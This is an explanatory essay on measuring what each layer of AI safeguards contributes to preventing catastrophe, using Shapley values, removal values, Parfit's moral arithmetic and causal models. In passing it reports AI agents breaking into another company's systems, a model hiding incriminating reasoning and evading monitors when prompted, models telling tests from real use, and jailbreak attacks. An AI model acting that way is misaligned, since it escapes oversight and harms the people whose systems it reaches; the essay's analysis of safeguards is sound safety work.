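# Measuring what each safeguard contributes to preventing an AI catastrophe

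## What are layered safeguards, and why is it hard to tell what each one does?

Defence in depth means relying on several protections against a disaster, so that the failure of one is not enough to cause it. The phrase comes from military strategy, and engineers later adopted it in nuclear power, chemical plants, aviation and computer security. A nuclear plant, for instance, must prevent fires, detect and put out those that start anyway, and still be able to shut the reactor down safely. Developers of advanced AI now describe their protections against catastrophe the same way. A safeguard is any measure, technical or institutional, that lowers the chance or the harm of a catastrophe. Safeguards range from the training of the model to law and emergency plans. A safeguard is a layer when it is one of several that a threat must get past.

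The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary risk framework from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. The policy covers several routes to such harm. Someone with an undergraduate science degree might use a model to make a biological weapon. Thieves might steal a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, and run it without restrictions. An AI system with wide access inside a company might sabotage work there in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, and it is hard to tell which safeguards, if any, helped prevent one.

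### Slices and holes

The best-known picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) contrasted two ways of explaining a medical mishap. The person approach looks for the nurse or surgeon who forgot something or was not paying attention, while the system approach looks at the conditions and defences around that person. Reason drew the defences as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, with holes for their weaknesses. According to *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, the holes open and close at random, and the hazard reaches the patient only when they all line up. Reason distinguished active failures, which are the errors and violations of frontline staff, from latent failures, such as a bad management decision or a flawed design. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations* explains that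 both appear as holes in the drawing. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, recount that the model took about ten years to develop, with direct help from John Wreathall, and has attracted both users and critics.

Layering is appealing because several weak safeguards can together stop more threats than one strong one. A layer's failure probability is the chance that a threat which reaches it gets past. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that has a failure probability of 0.01 with ten that have 0.1 each. The single safeguard lets through one threat in a hundred, while the ten together let through one in ten billion, provided that they fail independently and that the disaster needs all ten to fail. Independence matters because ten layers that fail in exactly the same conditions let through one threat in ten.

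In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply the cheese diagram to AI and compare layered safeguards with the control of infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing are all imperfect, but together they cut infections substantially. The diagram suits some AI risks better than others. Random holes represent malfunctions reasonably well, but a person who wants to misuse a model looks for holes, trying one phrasing after another or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking steps until something works. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They also expect defence in depth to help less with systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market.

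### The layers now in use

The table lists the main layers that developers and governments use or propose. Most of the weaknesses come from Bengio and colleagues.

| Layer | What it does | Who runs it | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data curation and safety training | Removes dangerous material from the training data; trains the model to refuse harmful requests | The developer | Attackers keep finding prompts that get past the training |
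| Input and output filters | Screen what users send and what the model returns | The developer, or the company that offers the model to users | They need extra computing power and remain open to some attacks |
| Monitoring of the model | Inspects the model's internal activity, written reasoning and actions for signs of deception or sabotage | The developer or deploying company | Current methods are unreliable, and some training can teach a model to produce misleading reasoning |
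| Sandboxing | Limits what an AI system can reach or change | The developer or deploying company | It rules out tasks that need direct access to the world |
| Account monitoring and access control | Finds and shuts out malicious users; gives vetted users wider access | The developer or deploying company | Some misuse is hard to detect, and enforcement can hinder honest safety research |
| Weight security | Keeps thieves from copying the model | The developer | It does nothing about models whose weights are already public |
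| Outside evaluation | Checks the developer's tests and arguments | Independent reviewers, auditors and government institutes | No standard audit exists, and some models can tell a test from real use |
| Regulation | Requires safety plans, risk assessments or incident reports | Governments, among them the EU, California and South Korea | The rules are too new for anyone to measure their effect on risk |
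| Controls outside AI | Restrict materials such as the reagents that a biological attack needs | Suppliers and governments | They cover only the threats that need those materials |
| Emergency response | Halts a system in trouble and limits the damage | Developers, infrastructure operators and governments | It begins after other layers have failed |

Some of these safeguards work through others, and some mainly limit the damage after a failure, so they do not form a simple sequence of barriers. A law that requires incident reports, if it works, does so by making developers run better filters and tighter security. Emergency response mostly reduces the harm from a failure rather than the chance of one. Developers are responsible for part of that response. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can stop a research workload from producing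 further output within 35 seconds of a command. Much of the rest is up to society at large. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* names stronger critical infrastructure and institutions able to respond to new threats.

AI developers say their strategy is to layer safeguards. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI promises defence in depth across the whole life of a model. It lists alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend), sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. It emphasises containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once its own staff use the model, and protection against misuse at scale after release. Anthropic used the same term for the deployment safeguards it planned against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. These had four layers, including access controls, and each was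 meant to catch what the earlier ones missed. Dung and Mai find the same appeal to defence in depth in the discussion of misuse in Google DeepMind's safety plan. In late 2025, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described defence in depth as a strategy that developers in general were adopting.

The fact that a strategy is shared does not show that it works, let alone how much each part contributes. Bengio and colleagues report that there is limited evidence on how effective safeguards are across the real uses of AI, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about theirs.

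### Why attribution is hard

Better evidence is hard to get for four reasons: no AI catastrophe has ever happened, the layers overlap, many organisations act at once, and both the threat and the safeguards keep changing. The absence of a catastrophe is the most basic obstacle. A doctor can compare illness rates among vaccinated and unvaccinated people, but the number of AI catastrophes is zero whichever safeguards were in place, and a run of zeros reveals little about a rare event. Suppose a weak set of safeguards leaves a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and a strong set leaves 0.1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90 per cent under the weak set and about 99 per cent under the strong one, so such a record would barely help to tell them apart, despite the tenfold difference in annual risk.

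When no catastrophe happens, nobody can be certain that there was one to prevent. Bengio and colleagues note that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If no attack followed, the safeguards may have prevented one, the models may not have been useful enough to a novice, or nobody may have tried.

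Layers also overlap. Suppose a model and a filter each stop 90 per cent of the harmful requests that reach them, and 1,000 such requests arrive. If the model comes first, it stops 900 and the filter stops 90. If the filter comes first, those numbers are swapped. Ten requests succeed either way, so the number each layer stops depends on the order of the layers as well as their quality. One layer can also improve another. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), on the release of its model GPT-6 Astra, describes alignment as the company's primary lever against misbehaviour by the model and monitoring as an additional layer, but OpenAI also uses what the monitors find to improve alignment. Some of the benefit of monitoring will then appear in the alignment scores.

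The risk of catastrophe depends on what many organisations do at once, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 for this reason. The earlier version committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument suits a company that would rather not pause, but the dependence on other developers is real, and it makes each safeguard's contribution hard to measure. A filter on one company's model reduces the total risk only to the extent that attackers lack a good alternative, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best openly downloadable models are less than a year behind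 the best closed ones. Users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and no developer can recall it. The same filter could therefore contribute much one year and little the next without any change to its code. The evidence is also scattered, because data providers, cloud companies, developers and hosting platforms each see part of what happens and share little of it.

The last difficulty is that safeguards change quickly. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. OpenAI changed its safeguards even faster after July 2026, when its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes stronger isolation for research workloads, tighter limits on internet access, and a new monitoring system that adds roughly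 20 per cent to the computing power used by the activity it watches. The threat then grew on 3 September, when OpenAI released Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a faulty network setting, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. To measure what network isolation contributed that summer, a researcher would have to separate its effect from those of the new monitoring, the new training methods and the new model.

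Astra also shows how one release can strengthen one layer and weaken another. OpenAI reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information into its written reasoning and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. The number of flags could therefore have fallen because the model behaved better or because its misbehaviour was harder to detect. OpenAI's other alignment tests favour the first explanation, and the evasion appeared largely in tests that pushed the model to evade. Even so, the drop in flags alone does not show how much the new training contributed, and a detection rate measured on Sol may not hold for Astra.

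### Three questions

People arguing about AI safeguards often conflate three questions: whether the whole arrangement is safe enough, what one layer adds to it, and who deserves credit for a disaster that did not occur.

Whether the whole system is safe enough depends on how the risk that remains with every layer in place compares with some standard, so judging it doesn't require knowing how much each layer contributes. Anthropic's industry recommendations take this approach. For known types of biological and chemical weapons, they say a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using its products or stealing its model weights. They leave the developer some freedom in how to meet that standard. A structured argument of this kind, together with its evidence, is called a safety case. The standard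 is often vague. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers' safety frameworks, unlike those in aviation or nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk.

A layer's contribution is the difference in risk between having it and not having it, which depends on everything else in place. A filter adds little to a model that already refuses nearly every harmful request, but it adds a lot once attackers have learned to get around those refusals. Engineers deciding which safeguard to build next, and funders deciding what to fund, need to know this difference more than they need a verdict on the whole system. A layer can contribute a lot to a system that is still unsafe. For example, cutting the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10 per cent does a great deal of good, but the remaining risk is still far too high. A very safe system, meanwhile, may contain a layer that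 could be removed without any noticeable change.

Measuring risk is not enough to settle how credit for a result should be divided among people and organisations. For example, a model might refuse a request that the filter behind it would have blocked anyway. The attack would still fail if either safeguard were removed on its own, but it would be strange to conclude that neither team had helped. The legislators who required the filter and the researchers who invented the method may also have a claim to credit. Weighing these claims requires a rule for dividing up shared effects, and people who agree on every fact about the attack can still disagree about the rule.

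## What does "contribution" mean when several safeguards guard against the same disaster?

A safeguard's contribution is its share of the total reduction in risk, and calculating it requires a rule for dividing that total. The rules in use give very different answers from the same facts. Suppose an attacker must get past three layers, A, B and C, to cause a catastrophe. The layers fail independently, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Real layers are rarely this independent, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. A serious attempt always succeeds with no layers in place, and succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 with all three. Together, the layers reduce the probability of success by 0.99, and the rule determines how much of that reduction to credit to each.

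### Stand-alone value and removal value

Write v(S) for the risk reduction from a set of layers S, which is the risk with no layers minus the risk with only the layers in S. In the example v(A) is 0.9, v(A, B) is 0.98 and v(A, B, C) is 0.99. Two simple measures of A's contribution are then:

Stand-alone value of A = v(A)

Removal value of A = v(A, B, C) − v(B, C)

A safeguard's stand-alone value is how much it reduces risk when it is the only one present. For A, B and C, this is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. These add up to 2.2, more than twice the true total. A safeguard's removal value is how much the risk rises when it is removed and the others stay. Without A, B and C let through 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 of all attempts instead of 0.01, so A's removal value is 0.09. The removal values of B and C are 0.04 and 0.01, and all three add up to only 0.14.

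To see where the sums go wrong, imagine 1,000 serious attempts and sort them by which layers would stop them.

| Layers that would stop the attempt | Attempts |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 360 |
| A and B only | 360 |
| A and C only | 90 |
| B and C only | 40 |
| A only | 90 |
| B only | 40 |
| C only | 10 |
| None | 10 |

Adding up stand-alone values counts an attempt once for every layer that would stop it, so the 360 attempts in the top row count three times each. Adding up removal values counts only the 140 attempts that exactly one layer would stop and leaves out the 850 that two or more layers would stop.

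Each measure is still useful for some decisions. Stand-alone value matters to a developer who has no protection yet and can add only one layer. It also matters for threats that bypass the other layers. If thieves steal a model, for example, the only layer that might still work is the model's own training. Removal value is the right measure for a team deciding whether to keep a layer, or switch it off for a week of repairs, while the rest of the system stays as it is. Reactor engineers rank components with similar importance measures.

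Removal values are easy to misread. They can't be added together to find the effect of removing several layers at once. The values for A and B are 0.09 and 0.04, which sum to 0.13, but removing both leaves only C and raises the risk by 0.49, from 0.01 to 0.5. A small removal value can also be important. C's is only 0.01, but removing C would double the risk to 0.02.

The sums are wrong in the opposite direction when layers need each other. Suppose a monitor detects sabotage by an AI system, a response team can shut the system down, and together they cut the risk by 0.9. Neither reduces the risk alone, because the monitor can't stop the sabotage and the team wouldn't know about it. Each layer therefore has a stand-alone value of zero and a removal value of 0.9. The stand-alone values add up to zero and the removal values to 1.8, but the actual reduction is 0.9. A layer may therefore have a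 low stand-alone value only because the layer it depends on is missing.

### Dividing the total

One way to make the credits add up is to introduce the layers one at a time and credit each with whatever it adds. In the order A, B, C, A adds 0.9, B adds 0.08 and C adds 0.01. In the order C, B, A, C adds 0.5, B adds 0.4 and A adds 0.09. Every order accounts for the whole 0.99, but the split depends on who goes first. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is the average over all possible orders:

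Shapley value of A = average, over every order, of v(A and the layers before it) − v(the layers before it)

Across the six possible orders, A adds 0.9, 0.9, 0.45, 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09, for an average of 0.435. The same calculation gives B 0.36 and C 0.195, and the three values add up to exactly 0.99. An equivalent formula sums over sets of other layers instead of orders. For each set of s other layers, it multiplies what A adds to that set by s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where n is the total number of layers. This weight is the share of orders in which exactly that set comes before A.

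A more intuitive way to get the same numbers is to split each blocked attempt in the table equally among the layers that would have stopped it. A gets a third of the 360 attempts in the top row, half of the next 360, half of the 90 it shares with C, and all of the 90 that it alone would stop, for a total of 435 in 1,000. The logs of a real system would not show this split, because they usually reflect only one order.

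The case for the Shapley value rests on four axioms, which Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, set out as follows:

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two players that add the same amount to every set of others get the same credit.
- Dummy player: a player that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a problem is a weighted sum of two others, so are the credits.

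Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies all four. Linearity is useful for safeguards because it lets us combine a layer's credit against different kinds of attacker. If 30 per cent of attackers are experts and 70 per cent are novices, a layer's overall credit is 30 per cent of its credit against experts plus 70 per cent of its credit against novices.

Stand-alone and removal values satisfy every axiom except efficiency, which requires the credits to add up to the total. The argument for preferring the Shapley value therefore depends on whether that requirement matters. It does when there is a fixed amount to divide, such as a bonus or a cost. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues, 2021) uses the Shapley value to divide an investment portfolio's risk among overlapping factors. With two factors, each gets half of the part they share. Colini-Baldeschi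 and colleagues note that an older index in reliability engineering, based on the chance that a given component's failure is the one that brings the system down, is also a Shapley value. More recently, the Shapley value has been used in models of cyber risk and in debates about philanthropy. But an engineer deciding what to build next has nothing to divide, so the efficiency axiom gives little reason to prefer it.

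The shares also add up on a logarithmic scale. A layer's logarithmic share is the logarithm of its failure probability divided by the logarithm of the whole system's failure probability. For A that is log 0.1 / log 0.01, or 50 per cent. B's share is 35 per cent and C's is 15 per cent. Order no longer matters, because A divides the remaining risk by ten, B by five and C by two, whatever came before them.

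| Measure | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone value | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Removal value | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Shapley value | 0.435 | 0.36 | 0.195 | 0.99 |
| Shapley value as a share of the total | 44% | 36% | 20% | 100% |
| Logarithmic share | 50% | 35% | 15% | 100% |

Logarithmic shares suit a team with a target such as "make success a hundred times less likely", since they show how far each layer has moved the system towards it. They are a poor measure of harm avoided, because cutting the risk from 1 to 0.1 prevents ten times as many catastrophes as cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01, yet both steps count the same. The method also fails for a perfect layer, whose logarithmic contribution is infinite. Finally, it assumes that layers fail independently. If they tend to fail together, the factor by which A divides the risk depends on which other layers are in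 place, so A's share again depends on the order in which the layers are added.

### Objections to the Shapley value

The most practical objection to the Shapley value is that it requires the risk for every combination of safeguards. Three safeguards have eight combinations, counting the empty one. Ten have 1,024, and can be added in more than 3.6 million orders. Sampling can reduce the computation. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used Shapley values to find which actions by AI agents drove extreme events in simulated economies, financial markets and social networks. They checked their method on small cases with four agents and five time steps, which give 20 actions and over a million combinations. Estimates from 1,000 samples typically had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the exact values, where 1 means the credits are in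 exactly the same proportions.

However, sampling saves only computing time. Tang and colleagues could rerun their simulation with some actions removed, but no one can rerun a year of real deployment without a particular law. Even in the simulation, they had to decide what "removed" meant, and they replaced each removed action with one that experts had labelled safe. Safeguards require a similar decision, since removing a filter could mean having no filter or going back to last year's, and the two comparisons can give the filter very different credit.

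The Shapley value also depends on how people group the safeguards. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues give an example with three players, any two of whom can achieve the whole result while one alone achieves nothing. Each player gets a third. If two of them merge into a single player, their combined share rises from two thirds to the whole. Grouping changes the credits in the three-layer example too. B and C together have a failure probability of 0.1, the same as A. If the analyst counts them as one layer, A's credit rises from 0.435 to 0.495 and the combined credit of B and C falls from 0.555 to 0.495, although the protection hasn't changed. A company that paid its teams by Shapley value would therefore give the team behind B and C a reason to list them separately. Logarithmic shares avoid this problem when layers are independent, since B and C have 50 per cent between them either way.

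Most of C's Shapley value comes from comparing C alone with no protection at all, a choice that no careful developer faces. C comes first in two of the six orders and adds 0.5 each time, which accounts for about 85 per cent of its Shapley value. The orders can be defended as a way to treat the layers fairly, not as deployment plans, and that defence is reasonable if the aim is to split a reward. But for deciding whether C is worth next year's budget, the number to use is the removal value of 0.01, weighed against C's cost and the size of the disaster.

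### When either safeguard would have been enough

For 850 of the 1,000 attempts in the example, at least two layers would each have been enough to stop the attempt. For instance, a model might refuse a request that the filter would have blocked anyway. In each of these cases, someone could say that any single layer made no difference. Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when more than one of its causes would have been enough to produce it.

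A similar puzzle arises for consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes cases in which one person's act changes nothing, but the results are bad when enough people act that way. Consequentialism then seems to give no grounds for condemning any of the acts, even though they seem wrong precisely because of the bad results they have together.

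The best-known treatment is "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that criticizes several ways of counting the effects of what people do together. One is to credit each person with an equal share of a joint result. Parfit imagines a hundred miners in a flooding shaft, whom four people can save by standing on a platform. Four people are ready to do so. A fifth could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is 20 lives, so counting by shares favors joining. But the ten others would then die, and no more miners would be saved, because four rescuers were already enough.

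In another version, the platform needs all four people, and one of them could save 50 lives elsewhere instead. That person's share of the joint rescue is only 25 lives, so someone going by shares would leave, and a hundred people would die so that 50 could be saved. Parfit concludes that people should compare what would happen if they acted with what would happen if they didn't.

The shares in these stories are the Shapley values, and Parfit's preferred comparison is the removal value. The two rescues are therefore a strong argument against using Shapley values to decide which safeguards to build or drop, but they don't settle whether Shapley values are a fair way to divide thanks or money afterwards.

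Comparing outcomes one act at a time also has a problem. Parfit gives the example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the outcome worse, given what the other did, so it seems that neither did anything wrong. In the book, Parfit answers that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. The people who performed those acts must be the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without that limit, the group could include someone uninvolved, because the victim would also have lived if the two shooters and that person had all acted differently.

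The same rule gives sensible results for safeguards. If A and B would each have stopped an attack and C would have let it through, A and B are the smallest group whose removal lets the attack succeed, so they share the credit and C gets none.

Philosophers disagreed about whether the appeal to groups was necessary. According to *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004), Jackson denied that it was a mistake for consequentialists to look only at the effects of single acts. Eggleston agreed with Parfit that it was a mistake, but thought Parfit's position implied that merely taking part in a group could matter morally, which would conflict with the reasons for rejecting equal shares.

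Parfit had by then changed his mind. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a rough draft, withdrew the appeal to groups and relied on a distinction between two senses of a right act. An act is objectively right if a person who knew all the relevant facts ought to do it. It is subjectively right if the person ought to do it given what there is reason to believe at the time. For a consequentialist, the subjectively right act is the one with the greatest expected benefit, which weights each possible effect by its probability. If neither shooter knew about the other, each had every reason to think that his shot would kill, so each acted wrongly in the subjective sense, and explaining why doesn't require mentioning the pair.

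For safeguards, the later argument seems to be enough. The engineers who build a filter do not know which harmful requests the model will refuse. They can expect the filter to stop some that the model would have answered, even if it later turns out that the model would have refused every request the filter caught. The filter may therefore make no difference to a particular attack, but that would show it was a waste of money only if the engineers had known beforehand that the other layers would hold, and nobody working on AI safeguards knows that. Parfit gives an example where someone could know, in which people are filling a cart with water for thirsty men in the desert and someone arrives with another pint when the cart is already full.

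The draft also helps with layers that need each other, such as the monitor and the response team. If neither exists, neither group of engineers can improve anything by building its half alone. Parfit calls this a flat valley, because no single step leads uphill. If building costs nothing, each group should build its half in case the other does too. In practice, an unused monitor costs money, so each group needs some assurance that the other will build its half. It is therefore better to plan and fund the two together.

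An expected benefit is often a tiny chance of preventing something enormous, and ignoring such chances is another mistake on Parfit's list. He imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any chance of one in a million or less. If every component of every reactor has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, one soon will. His parallel argument about imperceptible effects on large numbers of people is more controversial. Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts its conclusion but finds his three main arguments for it highly questionable. Parfit himself remarks that someone might plausibly deny that an imperceptible benefit is a benefit, but not that a very small chance is a chance. Safeguards against catastrophe mostly need only the argument about small chances.

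### What actually stopped the attack?

Investigators and courts often want to know which safeguard caused a particular attack to fail, though deciding what to build does not require knowing this. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, start with an example of two fires advancing on a house. Fire A arrives first and burns it down, but fire B would have done so soon afterwards. Most people would call fire A the cause, yet the simple test of whether the house would have survived without fire A gives the wrong answer.

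Halpern and Pearl describe a situation using variables and equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. They let the investigator test for dependence under a contingency, which is a hypothetical change to some of the other variables. If fire B had never started, the house would have burned with fire A and survived without it, so fire A is a cause.

Allowing any contingency at all would make fire B a cause too. Chockler and Halpern's full definition, in *Responsibility and Blame*, therefore has three conditions. First, the cause and the effect must both have happened. Second, there must be a contingency in which changing the cause would change the effect, but leaving the cause as it was would preserve the effect, even if the steps in between keep their actual values. Third, the cause must contain no irrelevant parts.

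The second condition matters most, as a standard example shows. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. In the contingency where Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle shatters depends on Billy's throw. But Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle, and if that fact stays fixed, the bottle survives even when he throws, so his throw is not a cause.

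This result depends on the model having separate variables for each rock hitting the bottle. In a cruder model, with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, both throws are causes. The same applies when an AI model refuses a harmful request before the request reaches the filter. Only the refusal stopped the attack if the investigator's equations include the sequence, but both layers did if the equations include only whether each would have stopped it. Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model a strength, because it lets people argue about which description of the world is better. They also concede that it is hard to show that any definition of causation is the right one, and the definition has continued to change, most directly in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

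Chockler and Halpern also measure how responsible each cause is for an outcome. If k other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on a given cause, that cause's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). When a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a responsibility of 1.

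If we ignore the order of the layers, this rule gives the Shapley values in the three-layer example. When all three layers would have stopped an attempt, two would have to fail before the third became decisive, so each has responsibility 1/3. When only two would have stopped it, each has responsibility 1/2. Averaged over all 1,000 attempts, the layers' responsibilities are 0.435, 0.36 and 0.195. The two measures match here because any one layer is enough to stop an attempt. In the 11–0 election, the responsibilities add up to 11/6, while the Shapley values, 1/11 for each voter, add up to 1.

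The definition gives an odd result when nobody attacks. Suppose a filter would have blocked an attack that never came. In the contingency of an attack, whether there is a catastrophe depends on the filter, so the filter counts as a cause of the safe outcome, with responsibility 1/2. Most people would call that too generous, since the lack of an attacker fully explains the outcome. Halpern and Pearl allow for ruling out unreasonable contingencies, and *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal. But people build filters to stop attacks, so it would be strange to rule out an attack as unreasonable. It is safer to describe such a filter as insurance that was never needed than to say it prevented a disaster.

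### Credit before and after the event

Much of the confusion about credit comes from mixing up a safeguard's contribution before an attack, which is a matter of probability, with its contribution afterwards, which is a matter of fact even if nobody can establish it. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each has a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame is defined as the responsibility a person should have expected, given what they knew when they fired.

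Removal value works the same way. Before an attempt, A's removal value is 0.09. Afterwards, it is 1 if A was the only layer that would have stopped the attempt and 0 otherwise. The 0.09 is the average of these 1s and 0s over all the attempts that might have come, so a single attempt gives a very noisy estimate of it. The problem is clearest for C, which has just a one in a hundred chance of being the only layer that would stop a given attempt. Over ten attempts, there is about a 90 per cent chance that this never happens. A manager who judged C by that record would probably scrap it, which would double the risk from the next attempt.

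A good decision can be certain to look wrong afterwards. In an example from Parfit's draft, ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, with equal probability. Closing the first of three floodgates saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing the second does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine in either case. The third gate is clearly the right choice, since each of the others would save only five on average. Yet whichever shaft the miners turn out to be in, one of the other gates would have saved all ten.

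Parfit also discusses whether what people deserve should depend on how things turn out. On the Causal View, it partly does, so a murderer is guiltier than someone who tried to kill and missed. On the Kantian View, which Parfit favours, only what people intended and tried to do matters. Applied to praise, the Kantian View would treat two equally careful safety teams alike even if only one of them ever faced an attack. That seems right for deciding whom to reward, because neither team controls who attacks. An investigation after an attack can also be used to correct the failure probabilities that all these measures depend on. To do this, investigators should check whether each layer would have stopped the attempt, including the layers it never reached.

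## When does an added layer contribute less than its own test suggests?

A test of one layer shows how often it fails against the threats in the test. The layer's contribution to a larger system depends on how often it fails against threats that get past the other layers, which are usually harder to stop. The difference can be large when one condition defeats several layers at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. At an AI developer, a thief with a stolen administrator password might be able to switch off both a filter and the monitor behind it.

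### One condition that defeats every layer

In a variation on the earlier example, a condition present in 2 per cent of attempts defeats all three layers, A, B and C. In the other 98 per cent, the layers still fail independently, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Testing A alone gives a failure probability of 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.118. The same test gives 0.216 for B and 0.51 for C. Multiplying the three results suggests that 0.013 of all attempts will succeed, but the true figure is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0298, more than twice as high.

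Tested alone, C stops 49 per cent of attempts, but behind A and B it stops only about 25 per cent of those that reach it, cutting the overall risk from 0.0396 to 0.0298. About half the attempts that get past A and B do so because of the shared condition, and C cannot stop those.

Removing the shared condition would cut the risk by 0.0198, to 0.01. Perfecting any or all of A, B and C against attempts where the condition is absent would cut it by only 0.0098, because the other 2 per cent would still get through. Adding a fourth layer as good as A but with the same weakness would leave the risk at 0.021, whereas adding one that fails half the time but is unaffected by the shared condition would lower it to 0.0149. Dung and Mai likewise think AI research should often favour techniques that fail in different conditions over techniques that fail less often.

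Reliability engineers have a simple way to allow for shared causes, called the beta-factor model. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failure probability that comes from causes that disable every copy of it at once. If two identical components each fail with probability p, then:

Probability that both fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose β, the fraction of each layer's failures that come from a shared cause, is 0.1. Two layers that each fail one time in ten then fail together 1.8 times as often as they would if they were independent. If each fails one time in a thousand, they fail together about 100 times as often. Assuming independence is therefore more misleading for better layers, because the chance of both failing independently shrinks much faster than the chance of both failing from a shared cause.

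The model is crude because it uses one number for all shared causes, and its basic form cannot represent a cause that disables only two of three layers. It also suits identical components better than a mixture of safeguards. In the three-layer example, the shared condition accounts for 17 per cent of A's failures but only 4 per cent of C's. Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures, but AI developers have few comparable records.

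### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Layers can fail together even if they share no parts and their builders have never met. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed why in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, using a model in which a large population of programmers separately write software to the same specification. For each input x, θ(x) is the proportion of those programmers whose software would fail on x. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes θ(x) as the difficulty of the input.

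Pick two programs at random and run both on input x. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs that the programs will meet gives:

Probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence would predict. The second is never negative, and is zero only if every input that can occur is equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even though the model assumes that the programmers work entirely separately.

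The same formula applies to safeguards if the inputs are harmful requests and the programs are filters built by different teams. Suppose a typical filter misses 5 per cent of easy requests and 30 per cent of hard ones, and one request in five is hard. The average miss rate is 10 per cent, so if misses were independent, two filters would both miss 1 per cent of requests. They actually both miss 2 per cent, because the variance in miss rate between easy and hard requests adds another percentage point. Most of the requests that both filters miss are hard ones.

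This result assumes that both layers come from the same population. If they use different methods, each has its own pattern of difficulty, and the variance is replaced by the covariance of the two patterns, which can be negative. For example, if one layer misses 20 per cent of the attacks in one half and none in the other, and the second layer does the reverse, each misses 10 per cent of all attacks but no attack gets past both. Layers with different weaknesses can therefore stop more attacks than independent layers with the same miss rates would, whereas layers of the same kind cannot.

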